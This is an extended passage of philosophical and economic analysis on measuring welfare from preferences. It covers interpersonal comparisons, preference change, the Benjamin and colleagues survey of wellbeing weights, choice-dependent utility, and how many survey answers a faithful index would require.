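Greaves and Lederman ask whether extended preferences can be combined even though people disagree. They begin with two requirements. On a preference-satisfaction theory, one situation must count as better for Makena than another exactly when she prefers it for herself. And if everyone would rather be one person than another, the first person should count as better off.

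These requirements can clash. Suppose that everyone, however oddly, would rather be Makena eating fish than Laurence eating fish, and would rather be Laurence eating meat than Makena eating meat. For herself, Makena still prefers meat, and for himself, Laurence still prefers fish. Writing > for "is better off than", we get

Makena with meat > Makena with fish > Laurence with fish > Laurence with meat > Makena with meat

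The first and third steps follow from their own preferences, and the other steps follow from everybody's preferences. The ranking is circular, so it cannot be a ranking of welfare.

The circle arises only because Makena and Laurence disagree about which meal is better if one is Laurence, and also about which is better if one is Makena. Harsanyi's principle of acceptance would prevent it by requiring everyone to accept each person's ranking of that person's own possible lives. Greaves and Lederman argue that any way of securing this agreement has a serious drawback.

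If "rational and informed" has its ordinary meaning, people need not accept one another's rankings. Olga may think so little of a banker's values that she would rather be an academic who longs to be a banker than a banker who is glad to be one. This preference is unusual, but it involves no factual mistake or inconsistency. If people don't accept one another's rankings, a measure built from extended preferences may contradict their preferences about their own lives.

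A theorist might respond that a fully informed person knows which lives are better, and that it is irrational to have preferences that go against this knowledge. Olga must then accept Neil's ranking of his own possible lives, because on a preference-satisfaction theory his ranking settles what is better for him. But she and Neil may still disagree about whether it is better to be a contented academic or a contented banker. If both are rational, neither life can be better and the two can't be equally good, because at least one of them would then have a preference that goes against the facts. Any disagreement between two rational people rules out a comparison in this way, so hardly any comparisons would be possible in a country of millions. For example, if a single rational person thinks education makes a life worse, we can no longer say that an educated life is better than an otherwise identical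 life with less education.

The last possibility is that rational people's preferences match the facts about welfare exactly, so rational people never disagree. This restores Harsanyi's unanimity, but with the strange result that what Robert would prefer if he were rational depends on what Sarah would prefer if she were, even if he has no interest in her. The idealised preferences may also be very different from anything the actual Robert values. And the account seems circular, because one life is better than another if rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those with correct beliefs about arithmetic.

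They conclude that extended preferences cannot be the basis of interpersonal comparisons. The argument against relying on unanimity is especially damaging in practice, since any real survey will include a dissenter. If the majority decided whether Olga or Neil is better off, Neil's welfare would depend partly on how many people share his values. Non-paternalism was supposed to prevent that, though many officials would find majority rule sensible.

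### Comparing desires directly

Greaves and Lederman do not think this refutes preference-satisfaction theories, and they mention two alternatives. One is to compare people by the structure of their rankings, for instance by treating two people as equally well off if each is in the tenth-best situation on their own list. This has the same weakness as the zero-one rule. The result also depends on how we divide up the list, because adding five almost identical seaside towns just below Maya's favourite would move every home below them down five places.

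The other is to treat the strength of a desire as a basic psychological fact that we can compare across people. For example, we say that one child wants another scoop of ice cream more than her brother does. How strongly people want their situations might let us compare their levels of welfare, and how much more they want one situation than another might let us compare their gains. Jacob Barrett set out an alternative based on desires in *Interpersonal Comparisons with Preferences and Desires* (2019).

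This approach gives a natural account of the buses and the ascetic, because Farah's desire for dialysis is stronger than a commuter's desire to get home early. But it also faces the problem of Jevons's multiplier, since a person whose desires were all ten times as strong would make the same choices. We might look at her effort, distress or brain activity instead, but we would first have to assume that strength of desire is connected to these signs in the same way in different people. Also, when we say one player wants to win more than another, we may mean only that she prefers winning to losing by more. In that case, desire has no strength of its own that would let us compare levels.

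Economists since Robbins have often concluded that there are no facts about how one person's utility compares with another's. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) quotes Kenneth Arrow's statement in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Arrow later adopted extended preferences, and by 1978 he agreed with Harsanyi that everyone's extended preferences would be the same. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends comparison using Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, which might serve as a common unit. That could help a hedonist, but it would miss preferences that are satisfied without the person noticing, as Amina's was when the refugees she had helped found a safe home.

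Christian List took a more moderate position in 2003. He compared the problem to translating an unknown language, where, according to W. V. Quine, several incompatible translations can fit all the evidence. List argued that even extensive evidence about people leaves comparisons of their utility open in the same way. He held that we can settle these comparisons by giving certain situations a special ethical significance, or by assuming a fixed connection between utility and something observable. Each of the rules for choosing a scale adds an assumption of one of these kinds.

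Greaves and Lederman think that a theory of welfare cannot simply leave out comparisons between people. They take it as obvious that they are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome, and that five dollars matters less to a donor than protection from malaria does to a child. If a preference-satisfaction theory can neither explain such facts nor explain them away, they say, we should abandon it. A defender could reply that the case of the slave is easy because almost anyone, whatever their tastes, would rather be free. The theory might then allow comparisons in extreme cases and leave most others open.

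### When one person's preferences change

A person's ranking may change over time, which could be a problem for comparisons within a single life. These had looked safer because they need only one person's ranking. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* describes Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school. If he went, he would become a successful banker and come to love banking and care nothing for art, without anyone having manipulated or coerced him.

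Voorhoeve measures how far each possible life would satisfy Paul's extended preferences. By Paul's present values, the best life is that of a successful artist who loves art, and the worst is that of a struggling artist with a banker's tastes. Paul finds his actual life exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.8 chance of the best life and a 0.2 chance of the worst, so it scores 0.8. The life of a contented banker scores only 0.3 by his present values, but after the change he would regard it as the best life possible.

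| Paul's life | By his values as an artist | By his values as a banker |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling artist who loves art | 0.8 | – |
| Successful banker who loves banking | 0.3 | 1 |

One option is to judge each life by the values Paul would have while living it. Business school then raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. This measure always matches what Paul thinks of his life at the time, but it ignores his interest in who he becomes. Paul's commitment to art includes wanting to keep caring about it. By this measure, a grant that helped him keep his love of art would count for less than one that turned him into a banker, because bankers' wishes are easier to satisfy.

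If we judge both lives by Paul's present values instead, business school lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. That respects the artist, but suppose Paul goes anyway and becomes a banker. Years later, someone offers to restore his old tastes. By his values as an artist, this would be a great benefit, but as a banker he would see it as a disaster. We would be judging his life by values he no longer holds.

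Averaging the two sets of values does not avoid the problem. Suppose he spends thirty years as an artist and ten as a banker, and we weight each set of values by how long he holds it. Evening classes in art appreciation might then count as good for the banker, even though he sees no point in them.

Some changes of taste don't cause this difficulty. Voorhoeve imagines a hedonist who plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant and then stops liking fish. She has always ranked combinations of meals and tastes by how much pleasure they would give her, so by this standing preference she should now book a steakhouse. Paul has no such standing preference that both the artist and the banker could appeal to.

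To say that Paul gains by moving from 0.8 to 1, we must also assume that a score on the artist's scale can be compared with a score on the banker's. Voorhoeve sets the worst life at 0 and the best at 1 on each scale, which applies the zero-one rule again, this time to two stages of one life. Greaves and Lederman note that if we could compare different people's welfare, we could treat the stages as if they were different people and then combine their welfare. Like Adler and Decancq, they simplify their models by assuming that each person's preferences stay the same.

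Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a public list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure and success in one's main projects, along with the means to keep or develop the values one wants to have. The usual objection is that a common list overrides some people's views about their own good. He replies that if preferences can change, no measure can respect all of a person's views, so a list may come as close as any measure can. That seems too quick, because a preference-based measure can still follow the preferences of people with stable values, even though it has trouble with Paul. A common list with common weights can be wrong about what is good for a dissenter who has never changed her mind.

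The problem is more awkward for an index whose weights researchers update. Suppose Nadia's weights are 3 for health and 1 for her choir, and a later survey finds that they are now 1 and 3. Between the surveys, her health falls from 6 to 5 and the choir rises from 6 to 8. Her score falls from 24 to 23 by the old weights but rises from 24 to 29 by the new ones. If her preferences are the same and the weights changed only because her circumstances altered the value of small improvements, more surveys in between might show whether she is better off. If she has come to care about different things, more surveys cannot show this, because her earlier and later selves may disagree about whether she is better off without either being mistaken.

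## Do survey choices show what each person prefers?

An index can follow Nadia's preferences only if researchers know her weights. The economists who proposed the 2014 index had too few answers from each respondent to estimate individual weights, so they pooled the answers. Three of them have since run a much longer survey with Kristen Cooper and Tushar Kundu. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) analyses 574,282 choices by 896 Americans, or about 640 each. With that many answers, we can begin to test whether stated choices reveal what each person prefers, or only what people in general say they want.

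### Starting from the respondent's own life

The respondents were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers cut a list of more than 2,000 aspects of wellbeing to 126. A respondent first rated three aspects of her life over the past year on a slider from 0 ("lowest level possible") to 100 ("highest level possible"). She then made six choices between pairs of those aspects. Nearly every choice was between two increases or two decreases, each of 1 to 8 points from the level she had just reported. If she had rated her family's happiness at 58 and her sense of purpose at 70, she might have to choose between raising the first to 62 and raising the second to 75.

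This is a big improvement on asking people to imagine a "somewhat" happier family without knowing how happy the family already is. The instructions, reproduced in the survey's web appendix (2026), told respondents to assume that only one aspect of their lives would change. Anyone who thought a choice made no sense could tick a box and give a reason, for example that neither aspect could change without the other.

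### From choices to individual weights

Let M_ij be the value to person i of one more point of aspect j. The researchers assume that she chooses a rise in aspect j over a rise in aspect k if

M_ij × Δw_j > M_ik × Δw_k

Suppose Nadia's weights are 3 for health and 1 for her choir. She should prefer 2 more points of health to 4 more points for the choir, because 3 × 2 is more than 1 × 4. She would be indifferent if the choir gained 6 points, and should switch if it gained 7. Researchers can vary the sizes of the changes to find roughly where she switches, and use that to estimate the ratio of her weights.

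People don't always answer consistently, so the researchers take logarithms and add a random error e. With m for the logarithm of M, she chooses aspect j if

m_ij − m_ik + ln(Δw_j / Δw_k) + e > 0

In Nadia's first choice, the terms before the error add up to ln 3 − ln 1 + ln(2/4) = 0.41. If her errors have a standard deviation of 1, she will choose health about 66% of the time. If she is more careful, so that the standard deviation is 0.25, she will choose it about 95% of the time. The researchers estimate a separate error size for each respondent, so people who answer consistently have more influence on the average weights.

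Even 640 choices are not many for this purpose, since 126 aspects form 7,875 pairs. Sixteen core aspects, such as physical health and not being lonely, came up in every round of the survey, and each respondent made dozens of choices about them. Most of the others came up in only one group of three, so a respondent typically made just four choices about each, too few to work out how much she cares about it.

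To get around this, Benjamin and colleagues use a hierarchical model. They assume that people's log weights on each aspect follow a bell curve, and they use everybody's answers to estimate its centre and spread. Their estimate for Nadia then combines the curve with her own answers. Suppose the typical weight on some aspect is 2, while her four answers alone point to a weight of 8. If her answers are noisy enough to deserve only a fifth of the influence, her estimated weight is

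2^0.8 × 8^0.2 ≈ 2.6

With 64 answers of the same quality, they would deserve four-fifths of the influence, and the estimate would be about 6.1.

This method is clearly better than pooling, which would give Nadia a weight of 2 however many questions she answered. It is also compatible with individualism, at least in principle, because it uses other people's answers only as evidence of what Nadia prefers. (The ICECAP-A, by contrast, uses the public's weights even when we know that Carla's are different.) But its errors make people with unusual preferences, such as Rawls's grass-counter, look more ordinary than they are, and the effect is larger the fewer questions they answer.

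Taking logarithms also means that every weight has to be positive. One of the 126 aspects is the respondent's stature in the community. A recluse who would rather have less of it can get a weight close to zero, but not a negative one.

### Family, money and health

The researchers express each weight as a multiple of the geometric mean across aspects. In the May 2025 version, the weight on "your children's health" is 67 times that average, far above anything else. Estimates for aspects involving children or partners use only the answers of people who have them. The ten highest-ranked aspects all concern family or loved ones, according to the team's conference slides. The next table shows averages for some groups of aspects, which the researchers formed by running a clustering algorithm on short descriptions of the aspects.

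| Group | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Family health and wellbeing | 4.17 |
| Love and relationships | 3.60 |
| Financial security | 2.70 |
| Sleep | 1.04 |
| Social justice | 0.24 |
| Social trust | 0.21 |

The standard survey questions, including life satisfaction and happiness, have weights between about 1.6 and 2. In the abstract of a revised version, Benjamin and colleagues conclude that respondents care most about family, money and health, "not necessarily in this order", and that happiness, life satisfaction and meaning are important but have lower weights. Kundu's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Development and Measurement of Human Capital* (2026), has the same conclusion.

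As in the 2014 survey, people may want some of these things mainly as a means to other things, and here the problem affects the whole top ten.

The low weights on public aspects, such as trust in the courts, are also hard to interpret. The May 2025 version suggests that altruistic concerns carry much less weight when people have to trade them against family and security. But respondents were told to consider only themselves and their loved ones when a choice involved a public aspect. To make this easier, they were asked to imagine moving to one of two copies of the Earth, both of which would continue to exist whichever they chose. Someone who cares deeply about justice for strangers would have had to set that concern aside, so her answers can't show how strong it is. These instructions may be sensible if the aim is to measure her own welfare, but they violate unrestrictedness.

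### What is a point worth?

Benjamin and colleagues explain that their weights depend on the unit used, just as whether people value grapes more than watermelons depends on whether we compare them by the piece or by the pound. Their unit is one point on the respondent's own scale, and people may use such scales differently.

Suppose Nadia's health improves, and she reports a rise of 2 points. With a weight of 3 per point, this adds 6 to her index. If she tended to spread her answers out more, she might report the same improvement as 4 points. Each point would then be worth half as much to her, so her weight would be 1.5 and the index would still rise by 6. How widely she spreads her answers therefore doesn't affect her own index, as long as she uses the scale in the same way when she rates her life and when she chooses, and from one year to the next.

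Comparing weights between people is more difficult because people use response scales differently. If Owen cares about health exactly as much as Nadia does but spreads his answers twice as widely, his weight per point will be half of hers, and he will seem to care less. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* reports substantial differences in scale use among about 3,350 Mechanical Turk workers who answered calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. These differences were correlated with demographic characteristics. Some of the apparent variation in people's preferences may therefore be variation in how they use the scale.

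The unit also affects which aspects rank highest. The lowest possible level of a child's health is presumably close to death, while the lowest possible level of feeling stylish is not very bad. A hundredth of the first range is therefore a much bigger change than a hundredth of the second, which must explain some of the very large weight on children's health.

As a check, Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the weights for a change of one standard deviation instead of one point. The standard deviation measures how much people's ratings of an aspect vary. The ranking of the aspects hardly changed (the correlation was 0.992), because the weights differ far more between aspects than the standard deviations do. But standard deviations come from the same 0 to 100 ratings, so using them would not reveal whether Nadia and Owen mean different things by a point.

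### Do respondents pay attention to the numbers?

The survey never offered more than 8 points of one aspect against 1 point of another. A parent who values a point of her child's health as much as 10 points of something else should therefore choose the child's health every time, and so should a parent who values it as much as 67 points. The researchers can distinguish these parents only indirectly, from comparisons with aspects of intermediate importance or from how rarely each parent chooses the other option.

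This means a common shortcut can distort the sizes of the weights. Suppose Nadia ignores the numbers and always picks the aspect she thinks is more important. She will choose 1 point of health over 8 points for her choir, even though her true weights are 3 for health and 1 for the choir, and the researchers will infer that health is worth more than eight times as much to her as the choir. If many people do this some of the time, the weights will come out in roughly the right order but too far apart.

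In the 2014 survey, respondents seemed to pay little attention to the size of an improvement. The new survey displays the numbers prominently and shades the change on the slider, which probably helps. Still, one check by Benjamin and colleagues gives some cause for concern. They asked people directly about each aspect in three ways and compared the average answers with the logarithms of the weights.

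| Question | Correlation with log weight |
|---|---|
| How important is this aspect to you? | 0.84 |
| How valuable would a little more of it be, given what you have? | 0.87 |
| How much would you give up to get more of it? | 0.93 |

The high correlations are good evidence that the choices reflect something people really think, and encouragingly, the question most like a trade-off fits best. But rated importance rises in close to a straight line with the logarithm of the weight, so a modest step in rated importance goes with a large multiplication of the weight. The researchers compare this to how perceived loudness rises with the logarithm of physical intensity. We would also see a straight line if people answered the trade-off questions mainly from their sense of how important each aspect is and gave little attention to the numbers. It matters which explanation is correct because an index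 needs weights with the right ratios as well as the right order.

### Saying what sounds good

Children's health ranked first and status near the bottom, as we would expect if people wanted to look good. To investigate this, the researchers asked 364 respondents how much someone would downplay wanting each aspect "because openly wanting it might make them look bad". Aspects with higher ratings tended to have lower weights, and the ratings explained about 15% of the variation in the average log weights.

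Although the association between embarrassment and weight sounds small, the fitted line implies that the least embarrassing aspects, such as children's health, should have weights about 15 times as high as the most embarrassing ones, such as having a higher income than the people around you. When the researchers removed the whole association, the order of the aspects stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

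Removing all the effect of social desirability probably goes too far, since parents don't love their children only because they are supposed to. In the revised version, the researchers therefore give a range of estimates, from taking the answers at face value to a correction they describe as possibly excessive. This seems reasonable for average weights, but it is less useful for individuals, because the correction depends only on the aspect of wellbeing. A man who admits that he wants to be richer than his neighbours would get the same adjustment as one who hides it.

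Some results don't fit the idea that people were simply trying to seem virtuous. "You doing your duty" ranked 103rd out of 126 and "you feeling generous" ranked 107th, though both would have been respectable choices.

### Choices without consequences

The survey's choices were hypothetical, so respondents' answers had no effect on, for example, their families' happiness. Benjamin and colleagues argue that this matters less than one might think, citing a beef steak experiment that Lusk and Schroeder published in 2004. People overstated how much they would pay for a steak when they didn't have to buy it, but the extra amount they said they would pay for a better steak was not statistically different from the extra amount they paid with real money. Since the index also depends on trade-offs at the margin, a general tendency to exaggerate might not distort it much.

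The comparison is only moderately reassuring, because most shoppers have bought steaks before and know roughly how much they enjoy them. Few people have had to choose between 3 points of purpose and 5 points of family happiness with everything else held fixed, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to imagine some of these changes fully. The medical students' rankings of hospital programmes are more relevant, because they were real choices involving several of the same aspects. However, that study did not test whether people's answers to hypothetical trade-offs predict what they later choose.

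People may also misjudge what an aspect will do for them. *Is Money Overrated?* (Perez-Truglia and Rubião, 2026) proposes a model in which people overestimate how much extra income would add to their life satisfaction, and so give income too much weight in their decisions. The survey's instructions should prevent this, because they tell respondents to assume that only the stated aspect changes. A respondent who chooses financial security because she expects it to make her more satisfied has misread the question. But this mistake is very natural, and it would raise the weight on money for a reason that a theory of informed preferences is meant to exclude.

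Carelessness is easier to detect, because about one choice in fifty set an improvement in one aspect against a decline in another, and a careful reader would almost always pick the improvement. Of the 5,466 people who completed the first survey and its main demographic questions, 3,358 passed the quality checks, and 896 of those completed enough rounds to enter the main analysis. These 896 were demographically similar to the larger group, but they had answered hundreds of repetitive questions for $1.50 a round, and people willing to do that may be unusual in other ways.

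Excluding careless respondents makes sense in research on average weights. The decision would be harder for a government that wanted an index for each citizen, because the people who failed the checks, more than a third of the 5,466 respondents, presumably have preferences too.

### When choosing changes what the options are worth

A respondent's honest, careful choices could still mislead an official about what would be good for her. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) borrows an example from Koszegi and Rabin about a woman called Norma, who has to divide money between herself and a friend. She always splits it evenly, because she would feel guilty about leaving her friend with nothing. But she is selfish, and she would love someone else to decide and give her everything.

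Suppose Norma values each dollar at 1 and the guilt of taking all the money when she could have shared it at −3.

| Outcome | Norma decides | Someone else decides |
|---|---|---|
| Norma gets $4, her friend gets nothing | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 |
| Each gets $2 | 2 | 2 |

An official who looked at Norma's choices would conclude that she prefers the even split and would impose it, although she would be better off getting everything. Bernheim and Rangel's rule for dealing with inconsistent choices doesn't help, because Norma's choices are consistent and she has made no mistake. Letting her hand the decision to someone who will certainly give her everything doesn't help either, because she would feel just as guilty about doing that and would still choose to share.

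Bernheim and colleagues show that the problem is general. Let U(X, x) be a person's utility from choosing option x from a set of options X. Adding an amount W(X) that depends only on the set doesn't change which option in each set is best. Her choices therefore fit U and U + W equally well. Since we can't infer W from her choices, just as we can't infer Jevons's multiplier, we can't use them to determine whether she would be better off with one set of options or another.

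To find out whether this matters in practice, researchers ran an online experiment in which participants divided money with a partner. In one decision, a participant could take $4 and leave the partner nothing, or take $2 and leave the partner $2. In other rounds a computer imposed the same divisions, and the partner learned that the participant wasn't responsible. After each decision, participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, happiness and overall satisfaction, and how fair and how unfair the outcome felt. The researchers used the participants' choices to estimate how much each of these feelings mattered to them, which let the researchers compare the value of the same division when the participant chose it and when the computer did.

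Participants were better off with a given division when the computer chose it without revealing the alternative. The difference was larger for the selfish divisions, so participants' choices overstated how much they benefited from the fair ones. This sometimes reversed the ranking, as it does for Norma. Just knowing that a more profitable option existed also made people worse off.

Other feelings helped predict people's choices even after the researchers took happiness and satisfaction into account, so happiness questions did not solve the problem. Bernheim and colleagues explain this by imagining Norman, who scores 3 for hunger and 6 for fatigue, where higher numbers mean he feels better. If he rates his happiness 4 and his satisfaction 5, he has given hunger twice the weight of fatigue in the first answer and half the weight in the second. The weights depend on what each word suggests to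 him, and may not match those he would use in choosing.

The experiment involved a few dollars, but the same thing could easily happen in a wellbeing survey. The question was "Which option do you think you would choose?", and a mother may feel selfish choosing her own health over her children's happiness. Her answer then reflects guilt that she would not feel if a new clinic happened to improve her health. This differs from trying to impress the researchers, because she might feel guilty even if nobody saw her answer. If so, the survey exaggerates how much of a policy's benefit should come through the family.

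A preference-satisfaction theorist will find the solution that Bernheim and colleagues propose harder to accept than their criticism. They assume that people's basic desires concern only their own mental states, which they recognise excludes anything a person never finds out about, such as what happened to Amina's refugees. The criticism holds without this assumption. If someone cares about being the one who left a friend with nothing, as well as about how it feels, her choices will be just as hard to interpret.

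### People in the same group want different things

"Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction" (2014) suggested separate index weights for groups such as people of similar age. Newer results from Benjamin and colleagues count against this, because they found that weights vary far more within demographic groups than between them.

Women gave more weight than men to not feeling anxious, the only aspect on which the two clearly differed. Older respondents gave more weight to physical health, and Black respondents gave more weight to not suffering discrimination. Democrats cared more about the fair treatment of women, and Republicans about having their culture and traditions honoured. Education made no significant difference, and income had no systematic effect. Parents and people with partners stood out most, giving more weight to several aspects of family life.

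People within the same group differ widely in how much weight they give to an aspect of wellbeing, even for the aspects on which people agree most. For the standard questions about happiness and satisfaction, someone one standard deviation above the middle has a weight between 1.84 and 2.59 times the typical one. Even at 1.84, that person cares more than three times as much about the aspect as someone one standard deviation below the middle. A weight that is right for the typical 45-year-old woman could easily be wrong by a factor of two for a particular one.

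There are two reasons to be cautious about the contrast. Some of the variation within groups may come from differences in scale use. The researchers also calculated each group's average from individual estimates that their hierarchical model had pulled towards the overall average. Suppose the typical weight on some aspect is really 4 for women and 2 for men. If people's own answers contribute only a fifth of their estimates and the overall average contributes the rest, the estimated weights for women will be only about 15% higher than those for men. The model therefore tends to understate differences between groups, especially on aspects that came up in few choices.

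The basic finding probably still holds. The model has much more information about the 16 core aspects, so it pulls estimates for them less towards the average. The 2014 survey also found high correlations between groups, without using a hierarchical model. Other work suggests that one person's choices are a poor guide to another's. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's choice between two life stories predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

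How much of an aspect someone already has is a better clue to the weight she gives it. For many of the core aspects, respondents who rated their current level lower gave more weight to improving it, as we would expect if each extra point is worth less than the one before. But the pattern varied, which Benjamin and colleagues explain by supply and demand. If people want security equally but some find it harder to get, those who have little will place a high value on getting more. If security is equally easy for everyone to get but some people care about it more, those people will work to get more of it, and may still value a further point more than others do.

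To test the explanation, the researchers asked respondents whether people who don't much want more of an aspect usually have plenty of it already or just don't value it. Where respondents thought people had plenty, weights tended to fall more steeply as levels rose. The correlation was 0.41, which supports the explanation but doesn't make it a precise guide to individuals.

A government could use this to improve its guesses about people who answer only a few questions. But two people who both rate their security at 30 may give it different weights because one longs for more and the other has never cared about it. The second person may also have adapted to having little security, and the survey can't show whether she has.

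### What would settle the matter

Most of the evidence that survey choices reflect preferences concerns averages. The correlations with rated importance, the check on standard deviations and the correction for social desirability all compare aspects across the whole sample. They support the claim that people in general put family, money and health first. To show that the survey reveals what an individual such as Nadia prefers, researchers would need to test the weights person by person.

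Researchers could start with the data they already have, estimating each respondent's weights from half of her choices and testing how well those weights predict the other half, compared with the average weights for all respondents. The individual weights should predict better, and the size of the advantage would show how much the survey reveals about her in particular. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the differences between them last. Researchers could also add a few trade-offs with much larger changes, such as 1 point on one aspect against 30 on another, to check whether someone who appears to value one aspect 20 times as much as another switches her choice when the ratio passes 20.

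These tests would show whether people's answers are consistent with one another, but people can be consistently wrong about what they would do. Benjamin and colleagues propose studying real situations that involve the same trade-offs as the survey, for a few aspects. Researchers could survey people who are about to choose between job offers, estimate each person's weights, and ask them to rate the jobs on each aspect. If people's own weights predicted their decisions better than the average weights did, that would be strong evidence that their answers reflect their preferences. If they did no better, an index that used them would capture individual preferences no better than one that used the average weights. Researchers could also tell a random half of respondents what studies have found about income and life satisfaction, to see how much the weight they put on money depends on mistaken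 forecasts.

Norma's answers would predict her behaviour perfectly, but an official who makes decisions on other people's behalf would need more than accurate predictions. To find out whether cases like hers are common, researchers would have to compare how the same change affects people when they choose it and when it just happens to them, using evidence other than their choices.

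## Can one index follow each person's preferences, compare people and stay affordable?

Respondents to the 2025 survey made about 640 choices each, but for most aspects of life that was too few to show how much a particular person cared. Van der Deijl argues, in five steps, that any measure of welfare both faithful to the preference-satisfaction theory and useful to a government would require people to answer more questions than anyone could be expected to.

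1. A faithful measure leaves out nothing that a person might have preferences about.
2. It combines these things as her own preferences do, even if the value of one depends on how much she has of another.
3. To be useful, it should compare different people or measure the sizes of changes, and ideally do both.
4. Each of these features adds to the number of hypothetical choices she must make, and together they require thousands at the very least.
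5. Nobody can make that many.

Researchers must therefore give up part of the theory, part of the index's usefulness, or some of each. Van der Deijl doesn't say which. He also doubts that better surveys would remove the problem. He says it has "a necessary component", because lives differ in a great many ways that someone might care about, including her hair colour and how sunny it is where she lives.

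He compared the 2014 index with the ICECAP-A by asking five questions about each, and later added a sixth about the form of people's preferences. The first two columns of answers below follow his. The third is for equivalent income, which he doesn't discuss.

| Question | 2014 index | ICECAP-A | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it restrict what people can have preferences about? | Hardly | Yes, to five capabilities | Not in theory; the 18-country study used income and four other things |
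| Does it restrict the form of their preferences? | Yes, to fixed weights near the present situation | Yes, though the steps between levels can differ in size | Not in theory; the 18-country study used one formula |
| Are the weights individual or pooled? | Pooled | Pooled | Individual in theory; pooled within broad groups in the 18-country study |
| Is the result ordinal or cardinal? | Ordinal | Cardinal | Ordinal, until someone chooses a scale |
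| Can it compare people? | No | Yes | Yes, once someone chooses a reference |
| How much must each person answer? | Rather a lot | Five questions | A short series of choices |

The third column is a problem for the argument because equivalent income, at least in theory, follows each person's own preferences, compares people and takes only a few answers. If Ann earns €30,000, ten choices of the kind that Burone and Decancq use would narrow her equivalent income to within about €30. Ten would be enough whether the choices covered five aspects of her life or 129.

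But she would have to imagine a life with every other aspect at its reference level. Benjamin and colleagues thought that comparing two long lists of aspects was too much to ask of survey respondents. Ann's ten answers also measure the value of only the life she has now. To find out whether a new bus route would help her, researchers would have to ask her again about her life with the bus, whereas someone who knew her weights could predict its effect.

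### Counting the possible lives

The fourth step of the argument relies on counting possible lives. The ICECAP-A has five capabilities with four levels each, so it can describe 4⁵ = 1,024 different lives. Van der Deijl counts 129 aspects in the 2014 index. If each had four levels, there would be 4¹²⁹ possible lives, or about 4.6 × 10⁷⁷. He holds that a full index would have to show how a person ranks each of these lives against every other. The correct figure is 136 aspects, which would give about 7.6 × 10⁸¹ lives, but this doesn't affect his point.

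Even 1,024 lives are too many for an ordinary survey. If a respondent were perfectly consistent, researchers could skip any comparison her earlier answers had settled, but she would still need to make about 9,000 choices to rank all the lives, 14 times as many as respondents made in the 2025 survey.

But researchers need all these comparisons only if a person's ranking of some lives reveals nothing about how she ranks the rest. Real preferences are rarely like that. If Nadia would rather have better health than a better choir when her job is going well, she would probably say the same when her job is going badly. Suppose the value of her life is a sum

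u = v₁(w₁) + v₂(w₂) + … + v_J(w_J)

where w_j is the level of aspect j and v_j(w_j) is what that level is worth to her. If we set the worst level of each aspect at 0, an aspect with four levels requires only three numbers, and 129 aspects require 387.

We can also let aspects interact in pairs, so that the value of music, for instance, depends on health. There are 129 × 128 / 2 = 8,256 pairs, and each adds up to 3 × 3 = 9 numbers. The table shows how many numbers describe one person's preferences under different assumptions. (One of the numbers in each case merely fixes the unit.)

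| Assumption | 5 aspects | 129 aspects |
|---|---|---|
| No structure at all | 1,023 | About 4.6 × 10⁷⁷ |
| Any two aspects can interact | 105 | 74,691 |
| Aspects add up, with steps of different sizes | 15 | 387 |
| Aspects add up, with equal steps | 5 | 129 |

The reduction is enormous, but finding 387 numbers would still require many questions. A choice between two options can at most halve the possibilities. If we knew nothing about Nadia beforehand, finding which of eight equally likely bands each number falls in would take at least 3 × 387 = 1,161 choices. That is too many for a household survey, but a patient volunteer could answer them.

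### Which assumptions can a preference theorist accept?

Assuming that Nadia's health and her choir add up does not violate unrestrictedness, since it implies nothing about whether either is worth wanting. But if the assumption is false for her, the index follows preferences she doesn't have, which violates individualism. Someone who accepts both requirements can therefore treat an assumption about structure as a hypothesis about a particular person and drop it if her answers contradict it.

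The economist Gérard Debreu showed that if someone cares about three or more aspects and her preferences are continuous, they can be represented by a sum with a separate term for each aspect exactly when her trade-offs among any group of aspects never depend on the levels of the others. This condition concerns only how she ranks options, so researchers can test it by asking her to choose between them.

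Some preferences that look like exceptions pass the test. If a woman's utility is health × music, the value of a concert depends on how well she is. But the sum of the logarithms of health and music ranks her lives in the same order, as long as neither falls to zero. An additive index could follow her ranking, though it would not preserve the sizes of the differences. If she also cares about sleep, and her utility is health × music + sleep, another point of music is worth eight points of sleep when her health is 8 but only one when her health is 1. No rescaling of her utility that keeps the same ranking can turn it into a sum, so any additive index would misrepresent some of her choices.

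A compromise would be to include only the interactions that matter to her. If 20 pairs interacted, the total would be 387 + 180 = 567 numbers instead of 74,691. But researchers might miss an important pair because they had not thought to ask about it.

Researchers can also shorten the list of aspects by letting each person choose what goes on it. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *A new method for valuing health*, describe an existing interview in which people name the areas of life that matter to them, rate how each is going, and divide up an adjustable pie chart to show how important each one is relative to the others. Owen could name his football club, which none of the 136 aspects covers. The interview comes closer to unrestrictedness than a long list does, and it takes far fewer answers. But it will miss many small preferences, and Owen's pie chart may show how important football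 is to him in general without showing how much he would value a little more success.

### Asking people for their weights directly

Devlin and colleagues also tried asking people to construct their own value sets for a simplified EQ-5D, with five headings and three levels under each. In conventional surveys, people judge whole health states and researchers infer the weights from their answers. Here, the respondent first picks the heading under which going from extreme problems to none would be most valuable. She gives that improvement 100 points and rates the same improvement under the other four headings against it. For each heading, she also divides 100 points between going from extreme to moderate problems and going from moderate problems to none.

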